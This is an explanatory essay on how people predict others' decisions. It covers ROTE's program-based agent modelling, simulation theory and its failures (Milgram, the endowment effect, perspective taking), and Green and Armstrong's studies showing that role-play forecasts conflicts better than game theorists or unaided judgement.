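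*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called ROTE that looks for such routines and expresses them as short computer programs. A language model reads a record of what an agent has seen and done, and writes many programs that might have produced that behavior. ROTE then weights each program by how well it fits the record, with a preference for short ones, and combines the best programs' predictions of the next action.

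Suppose the agent has six possible actions, and ROTE allows a 10 per cent chance that each action departs from the program. A program then gives a probability of 0.9 to the action it predicts and 0.02 to each of the other five. After four actions, a program that predicted all four has a likelihood of 0.9⁴, or 0.656. A program that missed one has 0.9³ × 0.02, or 0.015. If the two were equally plausible at the start, the first now gets about 98 per cent of the weight between them, so a few observations are often enough to pick out a simple routine.

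Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in a small grid world where agents walk around walls and move coloured blocks. Ten people acted out ten routines, and another 25 people watched part of a recording and predicted the next five moves. ROTE predicted people's next moves about as accurately as the human forecasters did, and more accurately than the competing methods, including one that inferred goals and beliefs. When an agent following a fixed routine moved to a new environment, the programs ROTE had already found predicted its actions less accurately than before, but still better than the alternatives did.

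The results varied with the kind of behaviour, which the average doesn't show. ROTE did better than people on repetitive patterns such as "move up if possible, otherwise down". People did much better when the agent had a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. But they also did better on "patrol the grid clockwise", which is a routine, so the distinction between routine and goal-directed behaviour doesn't fully explain the results. Jha and colleagues suspect that a more capable language model would write better programs for the cases where people did better.

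The test favoured ROTE because the people in the grid world were acting out routines that the experimenters had given them, so there was always a routine to find. Someone going about her own business may follow a routine for an hour and then drop it because she has remembered an appointment. Even a program that fits the first hour perfectly would not predict that change.

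## Imagining yourself in the agent's situation

A forecaster who knew about the appointment could predict the change of routine without any record of how this person usually behaves. She would imagine being halfway round the shops and remembering that she was due at the dentist in ten minutes, and she would find herself deciding to leave. She wouldn't need a formula for how people weigh shopping against dental appointments. People make forecasts like this so easily that they seldom wonder how they do it or how often they are right.

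### Pretending, deciding and attributing

Alvin Goldman divides the procedure into three stages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates them with a chess player who wants to know her opponent's next move. She first gives herself pretend versions of his goals and beliefs. Perhaps he wants her queen and hasn't noticed that his own rook is in danger. She then feeds these pretend states into her own decision-making, which produces a move. Finally, she attributes that decision to him and predicts he will play it.

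Predicting a choice by imagining yourself in the agent's situation requires the ability to make decisions using pretend beliefs and desires. Stich and Nichols point out that the mind also needs a way to produce those beliefs and desires, and a mechanism that stops you from acting on the resulting decision. Without that mechanism, a chess player predicting her opponent's move would move the opponent's piece herself.

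A forecaster could predict beliefs in a similar way. In *Varieties of Off-Line Simulation*, Nichols, Stich and colleagues give the example of Sven, who believes that all Italians like pasta and has just met Maria, who is Italian. A forecaster who pretends to share Sven's beliefs infers that Maria likes pasta. She then has to store the conclusion as Sven's opinion rather than her own, or she will act on his prejudice herself.

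A forecaster can't pretend to have each of another person's beliefs one by one. Stich and Nichols imagine one of them predicting whom the other would expect to become president if Bill Clinton died in office. The right prediction depends on whether the other knows that the vice-president takes over and that Al Gore is the vice-president, which the two have never discussed. The obvious solution is to assume that the other person shares the forecaster's beliefs unless there is reason to think otherwise. Stich and Nichols say that a forecaster who relied on a theory of reasoning would need the same shortcut. So when a forecaster imagines being in someone else's situation, most of the beliefs she uses are her own, and she has never compared them with the other person's.

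Robert Gordon, another founder of simulation theory, rejects Goldman's last stage, in which the forecaster concludes that the target, being similar to her, will do what she would do. In Gordon's view, she becomes the target in her imagination, so that "I" already refers to him and the decision she reaches is his. She therefore has to allow for the differences between them beforehand, whereas Goldman's forecaster has a natural point afterwards to check whether the target is really like her. In a passage that Stich and Nichols quote, Gordon describes a forecaster adjusting the pretend facts and values for differences in situation and past behaviour.

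Jane Heal's version of simulation theory covers only thoughts that give reasons for one another, but Stich and Nichols report that she doesn't require perfect logic and allows for the shortcuts and habits people rely on when they are in a hurry. Heal also thinks we can know without experiments that simulation plays a large part in how we understand people, while Goldman considers that a question for cognitive science.

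Philosophers also disagree about what makes one mental state a simulation of another. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests a definition with two main requirements: the simulation must resemble the original state in some significant respect, and the simulator must produce it by reusing the kind of mental mechanism that produced the original. If Lisa is looking at a yellow banana, someone who pictures a yellow banana by reusing his visual system is simulating her experience. Someone who pictures the Golden Gate Bridge is using the same system, but he isn't simulating her experience because his doesn't resemble it. Someone who works out what Lisa must be seeing from a knowledge of how vision works isn't simulating it either, because he is reasoning about her experience instead of reusing his visual system.

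### Predicting obedience

We can test whether people predict this way by looking at their mistakes. If people's decision-making has an odd feature that a forecaster doesn't know about, it should still affect her simulation, just as an engineer can get the right answer from a wind tunnel without knowing the equations. But a forecaster who applies a theory will miss the oddity unless her theory includes it. Stich and Nichols therefore looked for cases in which people behave strangely and forecasters fail to predict it.

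Stanley Milgram's obedience study is the most famous case. An experimenter told each participant to give a learner an electric shock for every mistake, with the voltage rising to 450. The learner was an accomplice who received no shocks but acted more and more distressed. Milgram described the procedure in detail to fourteen Yale seniors studying psychology and asked how many people out of 100 would continue to the end. Their answers ranged from 0 to 3. Short and Riggs (2016) recount in *Defending simulation theory against the argument from error* that 26 of the 40 participants, or 65 per cent, continued to the end. Forty people is a small sample, but the standard error is less than 8 percentage points, so even the highest estimate was far too low.

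Getting closer to the events didn't help much. Final-year students who watched from hiding, and who knew that the shocks were fake, often expressed disbelief as the participants carried on. Günter Bierbrauer later had people watch a re-enactment in which the participant obeyed to the end, or play the participant's part themselves. In his report of 1979, they still greatly underestimated how many others would obey. (Bierbrauer's players re-enacted a decision someone else had already made, whereas people in a role-play decide for themselves.)

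The Yale seniors may not have been simulating anything. Milgram asked them how 100 hypothetical people would act, and they may have relied on a general belief that only a sadist would continue. Milgram thought their distance from the real situation might explain the error, and a defender of simulation would say the same. The size of the error matters more than its cause to anyone who needs a forecast. The fourteen seniors were well informed and reflected carefully, but they all erred in the same direction, so their agreement didn't show that they were right.

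### Lottery tickets and mugs

In 1975 Ellen Langer reported an experiment on an office lottery in which tickets cost a dollar. Some buyers chose their own ticket, while the seller handed one to the others. On the morning of the draw, the seller offered to buy the tickets back. According to Stich and Nichols, people who had been handed a ticket asked for $1.96 on average, and people who had chosen one asked for $8.67. When Stich described the lottery to large classes of students and asked what they would do, almost none predicted a difference.

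A short description may not be enough for a good simulation. Nichols, Stich and Leslie (1995), in *Choice Effects and the Ineffectiveness of Simulation*, describe a version in which observers watched a videotape of the whole procedure. A man got a ticket, answered some grammar questions and wrote down a selling price, which the observers had to predict. In one tape he chose his ticket, and in the other he was given one. Ticket-holders in the researchers' own experiment had shown Langer's effect, but observers who saw the man choose predicted no higher a price than those who saw him given one.

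Anton Kühberger, Josef Perner and colleagues then tried to repeat the work and had great trouble producing Langer's effect. If choosing a ticket makes no difference to its price, observers who predict no difference are right. Kühberger's group also suggested that the effect, if it exists, may depend on a subtle combination of conditions that observers could have missed. Seeing the man on tape may also have led observers to interpret his behaviour instead of simulating his thoughts.

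Nichols and colleagues replied that a simulation should reproduce whatever happened in the room, as long as the observers saw it. They added that most everyday predictions are about people the predictor can see, so if seeing someone suppresses simulation, people can't be simulating very often. They also suspected a cultural difference, since the earlier participants were American and the new ones presumably Austrian.

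Their point about everyday conditions is a good one, because simulation would be of little use if it worked only when observers caught every subtle cue. But an effect that careful experimenters struggle to reproduce is an unreliable standard for judging predictions. Kühberger's group knew of only two positive reports, one by Langer and one by Nichols and colleagues. Nichols and colleagues could cite related experiments in which having a choice made people feel more in control of a chance event, but no exact replication by anyone else.

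An experiment with mugs gives firmer evidence. People tend to put a higher price on an object if they own it, which economists call the endowment effect. Nichols and colleagues report a study in which George Loewenstein and Daniel Adler let a university class examine a mug with the school's logo on it. About half the students imagined owning the mug and marked on a form the prices at which they would sell it. Then everyone received a mug and filled in a similar form, this time for real money. In one group, the students had predicted an average price of 3.73 dollars but asked for 5.40 once they owned the mug.

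Students who had made no prediction wanted even more, 6.46 dollars on average. Writing down a low prediction beforehand seems to have lowered the other students' prices. If so, those students had underestimated their normal price by 2.73 dollars rather than 1.67.

These forecasters were predicting their own behaviour a short time ahead and had already examined the mug, so their error is hard to blame on a difference between minds or a missing fact. Imagining that they owned the mug evidently didn't produce the attachment that actually owning it did.

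Psychologists call it an empathy gap when people in one state misjudge what they or others will do in another. In 2000 Leaf Van Boven, David Dunning and Loewenstein reported an empathy gap between owners and buyers of mugs. Owners overestimated what buyers would pay, and buyers underestimated what owners would accept. People who bid on a buyer's behalf offered too little and earned less money as a result.

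A buyer who underestimates how much an owner would ask for a mug may well be simulating. She imagines selling the mug, but she still has a buyer's desires, so her decision-making gives her a buyer's answer. She could correct the mistake with a general rule, such as adding a couple of dollars to the price she imagines an owner asking, or by owning a mug for ten minutes before making the prediction.

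### The argument from error

Philosophers and psychologists have used such failures to argue that people don't predict each other by simulation. In *Against simulation*, Saxe (2005) emphasizes the direction of the mistakes, which she compares with a mistake in physics. Many people expect a rubber ring that shoots out of a spiral waterslide to keep curving through the air, because they hold a mistaken folk theory of motion. People who rely on this theory nearly all err on the same side of the right answer, whereas someone who tested a model of the slide and measured carelessly would make errors on both sides.

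Our predictions about people share a bias, in that we usually expect others to be more sensible than they are. In one experiment, researchers convinced people that they were good at telling real suicide notes from fake ones, then admitted that the evidence was phony. The participants still believed in their talent. Short and Riggs report that when Stich and Nichols asked students to predict this result, most got it wrong. In a shopping-mall survey, shoppers who compared identical garments strongly preferred the one on the far right, a result that few people predict.

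We sometimes expect too little of people. Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich asked husbands and wives separately how often they were responsible for good and bad events in their marriage, and how their spouse would answer. The couples expected each other to claim credit and avoid blame, but Saxe reports that people took responsibility for good and bad events about equally. Students who didn't know the couples expected even more self-serving answers than the spouses did. Saxe thinks these errors match most people's belief that people are reasonable unless they have something to gain, and she concludes that forecasters are applying that belief.

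Defenders of simulation usually reply that the forecaster used the wrong inputs. Saxe accepts this explanation for one common error, in which people assume that others know what they know. The forecaster has failed to remove a belief that the target lacks. But Saxe thinks the reply fails when the inputs would have to be wrong in one peculiar way, and she illustrates this with Ted Ruffman's experiment on four-year-olds.

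A child and an adult sit in front of two dishes. The round dish contains red and green beads, and the square dish contains only yellow ones. Both watch someone move a bead from the round dish into a bag, keeping it hidden. The child knows the bead is green, but the adult doesn't. When the experimenter asks what colour the adult thinks it is, most children answer "red".

A child who simulated the adult correctly would realise that the adult can't tell whether the bead is red or green. If the child forgot to set aside her own knowledge, she would say "green". Neither process leads to "red". Saxe suggests that the children are applying a crude rule, "ignorance means you get it wrong".

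Short and Riggs have a rival explanation. To simulate the adult, the child has to ignore the fact that the bead is green. She doesn't yet have much control over this, so she also rules out "green" as an answer, and "red" is the only colour left. This ingenious explanation fits the result, but children of the same age make another mistake that is harder to explain this way. In an experiment that Stich and Nichols describe, two children see that a box contains only chocolate nuts. An experimenter then moves a nut into a bag where one of the children can't see it, and tells that child that something from the box is now in the bag. Four-year-olds in this position work out that the bag contains a chocolate nut. But when the other child is the one who didn't see, most of them say that the other child doesn't know what is in the bag, even though they can make the inference themselves and have all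 the information they would need to simulate it.

Short and Riggs argue that adults mispredict others because the forecaster is calm and the target isn't. Fourteen of Milgram's 40 participants laughed nervously and three had uncontrollable seizures, while the Yale seniors were considering a description. A forecaster who doesn't feel the pressure won't reproduce its effect on judgement. Short and Riggs add that a forecaster who reasons slowly will mispredict someone who decides in a hurry. This explains the predictions about obedience well and those about the mugs fairly well. It explains those about the marriages less well, because 83 per cent of the students who predicted the couples' answers explained at least one prediction by saying that people want to look good. Those students seem to have been applying a theory, although people's explanations of their own judgements are unreliable.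 Nearly all the shoppers, for example, denied that the position of a garment had influenced them.

Heal argues instead that the puzzling choices aren't rational enough to simulate. Being on the right doesn't make a nightgown better, so a forecaster who thinks about nightgowns will never arrive at a preference for the one on the right. Stich and Nichols object that Heal's idea of rationality stretches to fit the results. They mention two travellers who miss their flights, one by 30 minutes and the other by five. In a survey by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, 96 per cent of people predicted that the second traveller would be more upset, and they were probably right. It is hard to see why his extra distress is rational while the extra value people put on a mug they own is not.

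Stich and Nichols suggest dropping rationality from Heal's account and keeping the rest. On this version, pretend beliefs and desires set off only some of the mental processes that real ones do, and researchers have to find out which ones case by case. This makes the account more plausible, but it also means that a wrong prediction no longer counts against simulation, since the process may be one that pretence can't set off. Theory-theory has the same problem, because its defenders can explain any error by saying that the forecaster's theory is incomplete.

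By 2003, Nichols and Stich had partly changed their minds. They noticed that people predict others' inferences well but predict biased decisions badly. In *Mindreading*, they proposed that accurate predictions probably come from simulation and that inaccurate ones probably don't. Saxe disagrees because a rough theory is also usually right, which is why people keep using it. Her objection seems logically correct to me, since a correct prediction alone doesn't show how someone made it.

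The pattern Nichols and Stich noticed is useful even if their explanation of it is wrong. When forecasters imagine themselves in someone's situation, they can trust their predictions of what he will conclude from the evidence more than their predictions of what he will do under pressure.

### How to tell which method someone used

People tend to expect others to make the same choices they do. Lee Ross and colleagues asked students to walk around campus wearing a large sign that read "REPENT". Those who agreed thought that 60 per cent of other students would agree too, while those who refused thought that only 27 per cent would. Short and Riggs consider this strong evidence for simulation, since someone who predicts others' choices by imagining what she would do will expect them to do the same.

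The psychologists Bazinger and Kühberger argue that a correlation of this kind can't settle the matter, because a theory can produce it too. Suppose a woman who likes chocolate predicts that her new neighbour will like it. She may have imagined eating some. Or she may know that most people like chocolate, in which case her taste and her prediction agree only because she is like most people. She could also be treating her own taste as evidence about people in general, which is reasonable if she has little other information.

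In 1999 Perner and colleagues proposed a better test of whether observers simulate or use a theory. They used questions such as the area of Brazil, where the range of answers on the form influences people's estimates. Some observers saw two versions of the form side by side, and others saw only one. Seeing both draws attention to the difference, which should help an observer who has a theory about the effect of such differences. An observer who is simulating needs only the form seen by the person whose answer she is predicting, and a second form may get in her way. So observers are probably using a theory if seeing both forms improves their predictions, and probably simulating if it doesn't help or makes the predictions worse.

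In the experiments with different forms, the way observers saw the conditions did affect how strongly they predicted the bias. So a forecaster's answer may depend on what else she has just seen, even when the target's situation is the same. By the logic of this test, Stich's question about the lottery encouraged his students to use a theory, because he described both kinds of ticket-holder. The videotapes were a fairer test of simulation, because each observer saw only one.

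People may also use theory and simulation at the same time, as Schurz, Kogler and colleagues (2015) concluded in *Differentiating Self-Projection from Simulation during Mentalizing*. They scanned the brains of participants who were predicting which of two colours a student or a retired person would prefer. Some pairs were shades of the same colour, which are hard to put into words and so hard to theorise about, while others were different colours, such as green and blue. Areas along the midline of the brain were more active when participants made predictions about the student, who was more like them.

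### Predicting yourself and predicting others

Nicholas Epley and David Dunning found in a study published in 2000 that people predicted others more accurately than themselves, so similarity to the target isn't all that matters. Before a charity's daffodil sale, they asked students whether they would buy at least one flower and how many of their fellow students would. 83 per cent said they would, and on average they expected 56 per cent of the others to do so. In the end, 43 per cent bought one, so the students' predictions were 40 percentage points too high for themselves and 13 too high for everyone else.

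The students probably judged themselves by their good intentions and other people by how people usually behave. This is Kahneman's contrast between the inside and outside views. They would have predicted their own behaviour more accurately if they had ignored what they knew about themselves and used their estimate for the others.

The estimate for the others may also have come partly from introspection. Simão and Mata (2023), in *Self-other differences in social mindfulness*, also find that people expect others to behave less morally than themselves, and they trace beliefs about others' selfishness to people's own selfish impulses. If that is right, a student who feels tempted to keep her money may predict that others will give in to the temptation and that she won't. She would be consulting her own mind for both predictions, but counting her good intentions only in the one about herself.

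### Taking someone's perspective or asking for it

In 25 experiments published in 2018, Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Epley tested the common advice to try harder to see things from the other side. They told some participants to adopt another person's perspective and compared their accuracy with that of participants who got no such instruction. The tasks included reading emotions from faces, telling real smiles from fake ones, spotting lies and predicting a spouse's preferences. Most people who heard about the tasks beforehand expected perspective taking to help.

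Instructing people to imagine the other person's perspective did not consistently help them predict that person's views, and overall it made them slightly less accurate, if anything. It sometimes made them more confident. The instruction did make people less likely to assume that the other person shared their own views, but the guesses they made instead were no better. In the final experiment, people made more accurate predictions when they talked to the other person and asked about his or her views, but not when they only imagined those views.

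Participants in these experiments who received no instruction could still imagine the other person's point of view, and many probably did. The comparison therefore measures what a deliberate effort adds, not whether imagination is useful at all. Most of the tasks also involved judging what someone felt or liked, rather than predicting a decision in an unfamiliar situation. The results still fit the three-stage account well. A forecaster who tries harder to pretend has only the beliefs and desires she already thought the target had, but she can learn of new ones in a conversation.

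Asking the target directly works better for some questions than for others. A husband can say whether he would enjoy a week in Paris. But in the daffodil study, far more students said they would buy a flower than bought one, and the students who imagined owning a mug were also poor at predicting their own price. An opponent in a lawsuit may have good reasons to lie. It is often safer to ask the target about what goes into the decision, such as what he knows, what he wants and what he thinks will happen if he refuses, and to predict the decision separately.

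### When an imagined forecast is unsafe

A forecaster should be wary of imagining herself in the agent's situation when the agent will be frightened, angry, in pain or under orders and she is sitting comfortably at a desk. She should be just as wary when the agent already owns something she only imagines owning. In either case, she can look for records of what people did in the same state, or put herself in a mild version of it.

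It is also a bad sign if a forecaster finds a choice unthinkable but can't say what would stop her from making it. The Yale seniors easily imagined a refusal. She can test her forecast by going through the situation one step at a time, because Milgram's participants repeatedly decided whether to give a shock slightly stronger than the last one, rather than deciding once whether to give someone 450 volts.

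The predictor's own knowledge can also distort her prediction. If she knows how events turned out, or which of two offers is a trick, she should write down what the target knows and check whether her prediction relies on anything else. The list will be incomplete because she won't notice every belief of her own that she has attributed to him, so it helps to show it to someone who knows him.

Stich and Nichols, following Heal, describe several ways in which a forecaster's other beliefs can affect a simulation that would otherwise have worked. Suppose she wants to know whether a friend will accept a job at a hospital. She may have a false belief about his religion and imagine scruples he doesn't have. She may be furious about something else and decide more rashly than he would. She may stop thinking after a minute, whereas he will lie awake for a week and remember something that changes his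 mind. Or she may correctly conclude that he will refuse, and then abandon the prediction because someone who knows him well expects him to accept.

Some of these problems are easy to reduce. She can write down her forecast before hearing anyone else's, and imagine the decision again the next day in a different mood. If her forecast changes although she has learned nothing new about her friend, it depended on her mood, and she shouldn't rely much on either version.

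## Having people act the situation out

To predict how a strike or a takeover will go, a forecaster has to imagine both sides, whereas predicting whether a friend will take a job involves only one person's decision. What each side does next also depends on how the other has just behaved. If two negotiators each speak four times and have three plausible replies every time, the talks could go 6,561 ways (3⁸), which is too many for anyone to imagine. In a role-play, the players follow one of these paths without the forecaster having to choose it. She can then give the same roles to another group and see whether it reaches the same outcome.

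Most of the research on role-play as a forecasting method comes from J. Scott Armstrong and Kesten Green. They had people act out real conflicts, so they could compare the players' decisions with what the parties actually did.

### From briefing to forecast

*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) describes a procedure in which each player receives a description of one role and adopts it before reading about the conflict. The order probably matters, because people read the same facts differently depending on whose side they are on. Green cites an experiment in which Babcock and colleagues gave participants identical papers about a dispute, after telling half that they were the complainant's lawyer and half that they were the defendant's. The two groups disagreed about what a fair judgment would be. Real parties presumably have the same bias, so a forecaster wants the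 players to have it too.

The players form groups, with one person in each role. They put on name badges, introduce themselves in character and improvise while staying true to the description. They continue until they reach a decision or run out of time. Each player has a list of decisions the real parties might have made, and at the end marks the one that matches the group's. If time ran out, the players mark the one they think the group would have reached.

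Green scored each group's decision as a separate forecast. Someone predicting an ongoing conflict would instead take the groups' most common decision as her forecast. She could also use the share of groups that chose each option as a rough probability for that option.

In one of Green's conflicts, nurses had gone on strike because management was offering them a much smaller pay rise than it had already given to intensive care nurses and junior doctors. Each group of players had two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator. Green asked most of the players which side they would identify with in a pay dispute and cast them accordingly, giving the mediator's part to people with no strong preference. The two sides arranged their own meetings. If they hadn't settled after 30 minutes, they had to accept the mediator, a rule that imitated a new employment law.

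In all, 110 people acted out the dispute in 22 groups. Most were students, who usually took 45 minutes to an hour. Eighteen of the groups, or 82 per cent, chose a compromise, which matched the real outcome. A random choice among the three options would have been right a third of the time.

Two of the groups consisted of people with relevant experience, such as union negotiators and professional mediators. Neither group had reached an agreement when Green stopped them after an hour and a half, but both then marked the correct option as the likely result. The students may have settled sooner because they didn't have to live with the settlement.

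The nurses' dispute was fairly easy to predict without acting it out. Green gave the same description to 22 people who only read it and picked the most likely decision, and 68 per cent were right. He calls this method unaided judgement. With samples this small, a gap of 14 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

### Students against game theorists

Green tested whether game theorists could predict what would happen in real conflicts. He e-mailed descriptions of five conflicts to 558 of them, and later sent a description of the nurses' dispute to those who had made predictions. Only 21 took part. Most of those who gave a reason for refusing said they were too busy, but six thought it inappropriate to apply game theory to these problems. One of the six said his work was meant to help a player act in the player's own interests, rather than to predict what would happen.

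Across the six conflicts, an average of 37 per cent of the game theorists' forecasts were correct, compared with 28 per cent for unaided judgement and 64 per cent for role-play. Random guessing would have been correct 27 per cent of the time.

Other accounts of the same study give 28 per cent for the game theorists, 27 for unaided judgement and 61 for role-play. These figures come from Armstrong (2002), *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, which leaves out one of the six conflicts. Without it, the game theorists did no better than guessing. In the omitted conflict, the board of a drug company had to decide what to do about a drug called Panalba. All the players were directors, and nobody represented the consumers or the regulator, so the opposing parties never met. The game theorists were right 84 per cent of the time and the role-players 76 per cent. The real directors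 had acted in their own interests, as simple economic models assume people do, and this may be why the game theorists did so well.

The conflicts Green picked earlier may not have suited game theory. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) added three examples of the kinds of conflict that game theorists had themselves tried to predict. One was the 1975 dispute in which Syria began filling a reservoir on the Euphrates and Iraq threatened to bomb the dam. Green left out Panalba, so there were eight conflicts in all.

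| Conflict | Random guessing | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists and their government | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| American football players and team owners | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| Appliance maker and supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| Takeover of a telephone company | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| Steel company's investment | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
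| Employee's pay grade | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| Syria and Iraq | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses and management | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

The game theorists did better on the new conflicts than on the old ones, but over all eight they were no more accurate than students using unaided judgement. (*Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004), an earlier version of the study, gives the students' accuracy as 32 per cent.) Game theorists who had more experience or who spent longer on the problems did no better than the others.

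Few people expect this. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong asked 77 audience members, including academics, business school alumni and conflict managers, how accurate they thought each method would be. The median guess was 50 per cent for game theorists and only 40 per cent for students in a role-play.

Role-play did even better when Green pooled the groups by taking their most common decision, which was correct in seven of the eight conflicts. The game theorists' most common forecast was correct in three. Pooling works when the wrong answers differ from one another. In the telephone takeover, only four of the ten groups were right, but the other six didn't all make the same mistake. The game theorists often shared a mistake. In the steel company's case, 56 per cent of them predicted that the board would buy no new plants, but it bought two.

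### Thinking about the roles without acting them

Thinking about each side's point of view does not seem to explain why the students in the role-plays did well. Negotiators are often told to put themselves in the other side's shoes, and a forecaster can do that alone. *Role thinking* (Green and Armstrong, 2009) tested this advice on nine conflicts by asking people to consider how each party would see the situation and then predict the decision. Naval postgraduate students, who were treated as experts, were right 31 per cent of the time, and second-year organisational behaviour students 33 per cent. Random guessing would have scored 28 per cent. When groups acted out the same conflicts, 60 per cent of their decisions were right.

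These results agree with the perspective-taking experiments, in which trying harder to imagine another person's view didn't improve accuracy. Together they make it unlikely that role-play works by making people use their imaginations more. The obvious remaining explanation is that the players interact. When one side makes an insulting offer, the other side actually refuses it, and the first has to think again. Someone working alone would have to imagine both the offer and the refusal, and may not think of either.

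The comparison doesn't isolate interaction perfectly, because a role-player, unlike a role-thinker, has only one side to care about. The Panalba case suggests that this matters. The directors had no opponents in the room, but 76 per cent of the role-play forecasts were right, against 34 per cent for unaided judgement. Discussing the company's problem as directors was evidently enough to change what people decided. Discussion without roles seems to have less effect, since some of Armstrong's unaided judges had talked the problem over in pairs and unaided judgement still did badly on most of the conflicts. Reading the role descriptions doesn't explain the difference either, because Armstrong and Hutcherson found that judges who received them were no more accurate.

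An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by giving each person one role and asking what that party would decide, without letting the parties meet. If accuracy stayed near 30 per cent, most of the gain from role-playing would be due to the interaction between the parties.

### Using similar conflicts

A forecaster who can't find people to act out a conflict can look for similar conflicts in the past. People already do this, but they tend to stop at one striking case. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, proposed a more disciplined procedure. An expert lists all the similar conflicts she can think of, rates how similar each one is, and says which of the possible outcomes best matches how it ended. Someone else then takes the outcome of the most similar conflict as the forecast.

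For the nurses' dispute, an expert might recall a teachers' strike that ended in a compromise and a bus drivers' strike that the employer won. If she rates the teachers' strike 8 out of 10 for similarity and the bus drivers' strike 4, the forecast is a compromise, even if she expects the nurses to lose.

Experts who worked alone with structured analogies were right about the eight conflicts 45 per cent of the time, compared with about a third of the time for experts who used only their judgement. Role-play was more accurate than either method, but structured analogies need only about an hour of one expert's time.

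The method applies a general rule because it bases the forecast on what happened in similar cases. There may be only two or three such cases, so the rate of any outcome among them is imprecise, and the expert may most easily remember the conflicts that support her opinion. Having her write down the list and the ratings before anyone derives the forecast reduces this danger, though she can still see which forecast her ratings will produce.

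### How strong is the evidence?

The studies contain hundreds of forecasts but only eight or nine conflicts. In his first study, Green compared the methods with a statistical test that treats every forecast as separate evidence, which overstates the case for role-play. All the groups playing a conflict read the same description, so if it hints at the outcome, 20 groups can be right for the same reason.

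Counting each conflict once is safer. Role-play was more accurate than the game theorists in all eight conflicts, which would happen once in 256 times if the two methods were equally good. Its average lead was 31 percentage points, with a standard error of about 4. But its own accuracy ranged from 29 to 90 per cent. A forecaster facing a similar conflict can therefore be fairly confident that role-play is the better method, but much less confident that it will give the right answer.

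The results also come almost entirely from two people who worked together. In 2005 Green could find no other research comparing reasonable ways of forecasting decisions in conflicts. His first study took the role-play results for four of its six conflicts from Armstrong's earlier experiments. Knowledge at Wharton's *Role Playing as a Forecasting Tool* reports figures of 56 per cent for role-play and 16 per cent for expert opinion from Armstrong's earlier work, but these overlap with Green's data, so they aren't separate confirmation. Armstrong and Green both asked game theorists to repeat the experiments, and nobody seems to have done so.

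Someone who knows how a conflict ended may describe it in a way that points to the ending. Armstrong invented some details of the Panalba case to make it obvious how extreme it was. In every conflict except the nurses' dispute and the football players' dispute, the researchers also drew up the list of possible decisions after the outcome was known. These problems probably inflate the accuracy of every method, because all the forecasters received the same material. They explain role-play's higher accuracy only if the hints help people who are acting more than people who are reading.

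A forecaster who lists the options before the outcome may also leave out what actually happens. Green asked five people to rate how useful each option would have been as a forecast, and in three of the eight conflicts most of them thought that even his list had no option that fully described the real decision. Role-play forecasts still scored higher on this looser measure, averaging 6.6 out of 10 for usefulness, compared with 4.3 for the game theorists' forecasts and 4.1 for options picked at random.

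### The game theorists' reply

The *International Journal of Forecasting* published several commentaries alongside Green's first study. Erev, Roth and colleagues (2002), in *Predictive value and the usefulness of game theoretic models*, and Paul Goodwin both suggested that game theorists might forecast some types of conflict better than others. Green added the three new conflicts in response. In a later paper, Erev, Roth and colleagues point out that a single well-chosen example can show that a theory is false, but judging how useful it is as an approximation requires its average accuracy over many cases. The eight conflicts are a weak basis for such an average, since there are few of them and researchers picked them partly because information was easy to find.

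It is also possible that Green didn't test game theory at all. He asked the game theorists how they had reached their predictions, and five students who had taken game theory courses rated how far the answers applied game theory. The average rating was 2.2 on a scale from 0 to 10, and Green found no evidence that any of the game theorists had built a formal model. Forecasts whose explanations showed more knowledge of game theory were right 48 per cent of the time and the others 33 per cent, but the difference could be due to chance. The study shows that game theorists' opinions about a conflict are a poor guide to its outcome, but not how well a carefully fitted model, such as those that predict laboratory games well, would have done. Such a model needs payoffs, though, and one game theorist refused to take part because the descriptions gave too little information about the parties' preferences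 to identify a model.

*Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016), a student's summary of a commentary by G. Wright, reports Bolton's objection that role-play depends on game theory, because the designer must understand the conflict's structure to set up the roles. The objection is partly right, since the designer must know who can make decisions and what they stand to lose. But Green got most of this information from news reports and from people involved in the conflicts, and the students who played the roles needed no theory.

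Wright himself thought that game theory could do little to forecast one-off conflicts. He suggested that people have useful experience of disputes but don't see its relevance until they are in one. If so, older players should do better than students. Only two groups of experienced players acted out the nurses' dispute, which is too few to settle this.

In his reply, *Embroiled in a conflict*, Green (2002) maintained that role-play was still preferable. He also questioned the common defence that game theory is useful for purposes other than forecasting. He argued that advice may be unsound if it is based on a theory that can't predict what people will do. That seems too strong to me, because a theory can help a negotiator notice an option she had missed even if it can't predict what the other side will choose.

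### How a role-play fails

The most common role-play decision was wrong in only one conflict, the artists' protest, a dispute between Dutch artists and their government about financial support. The government gave in to the artists' demands, but only 4 of the 14 groups reached that decision. The most popular choice was a similar but smaller concession, so a forecaster who relied on it would have been right that the government would concede but underestimated how much.

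She would also have had some warning, because the groups disagreed. When ten groups reach four different decisions, the result depends on small things that happen in the role-play, and it may have depended on small things in the real conflict too. The share of groups that reached each decision is then more useful than the most common decision alone, because a less common result may still be a risk worth preparing for. Armstrong once had people role-play a negotiation over royalties between the International Institute of Forecasters and its publisher, John Wiley. The most common result was an agreement, but 42 per cent of the role-plays ended with the contract cancelled, while only 12 per cent of the predictions by unaided judgement were for cancellation. The parties did cancel the contract.

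The groups may agree and still be wrong, because they all work from the same description. If it leaves out a secret promise or a director who is about to resign, they may all reach the same wrong decision, and adding more groups won't help. The forecaster can ask the people involved to comment on a draft of the description, as Green did for the dispute over an employee's pay grade. She can also give some groups a version with a doubtful fact changed. If the decision changes too, she needs to find out which version is true.

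Players can also be too agreeable. Students who have nothing at stake and need to get to class may compromise when the real parties would fight, which would make role-play look accurate in disputes that end in compromise. This can't fully explain Green's results, because 60 per cent of the groups playing the football dispute ended up with a long strike, as the real parties did. But a forecaster should be suspicious if the players settle within minutes or drop out of character. Some of Green's groups had little more than half an hour for the steel company's case and complained that this was too short.

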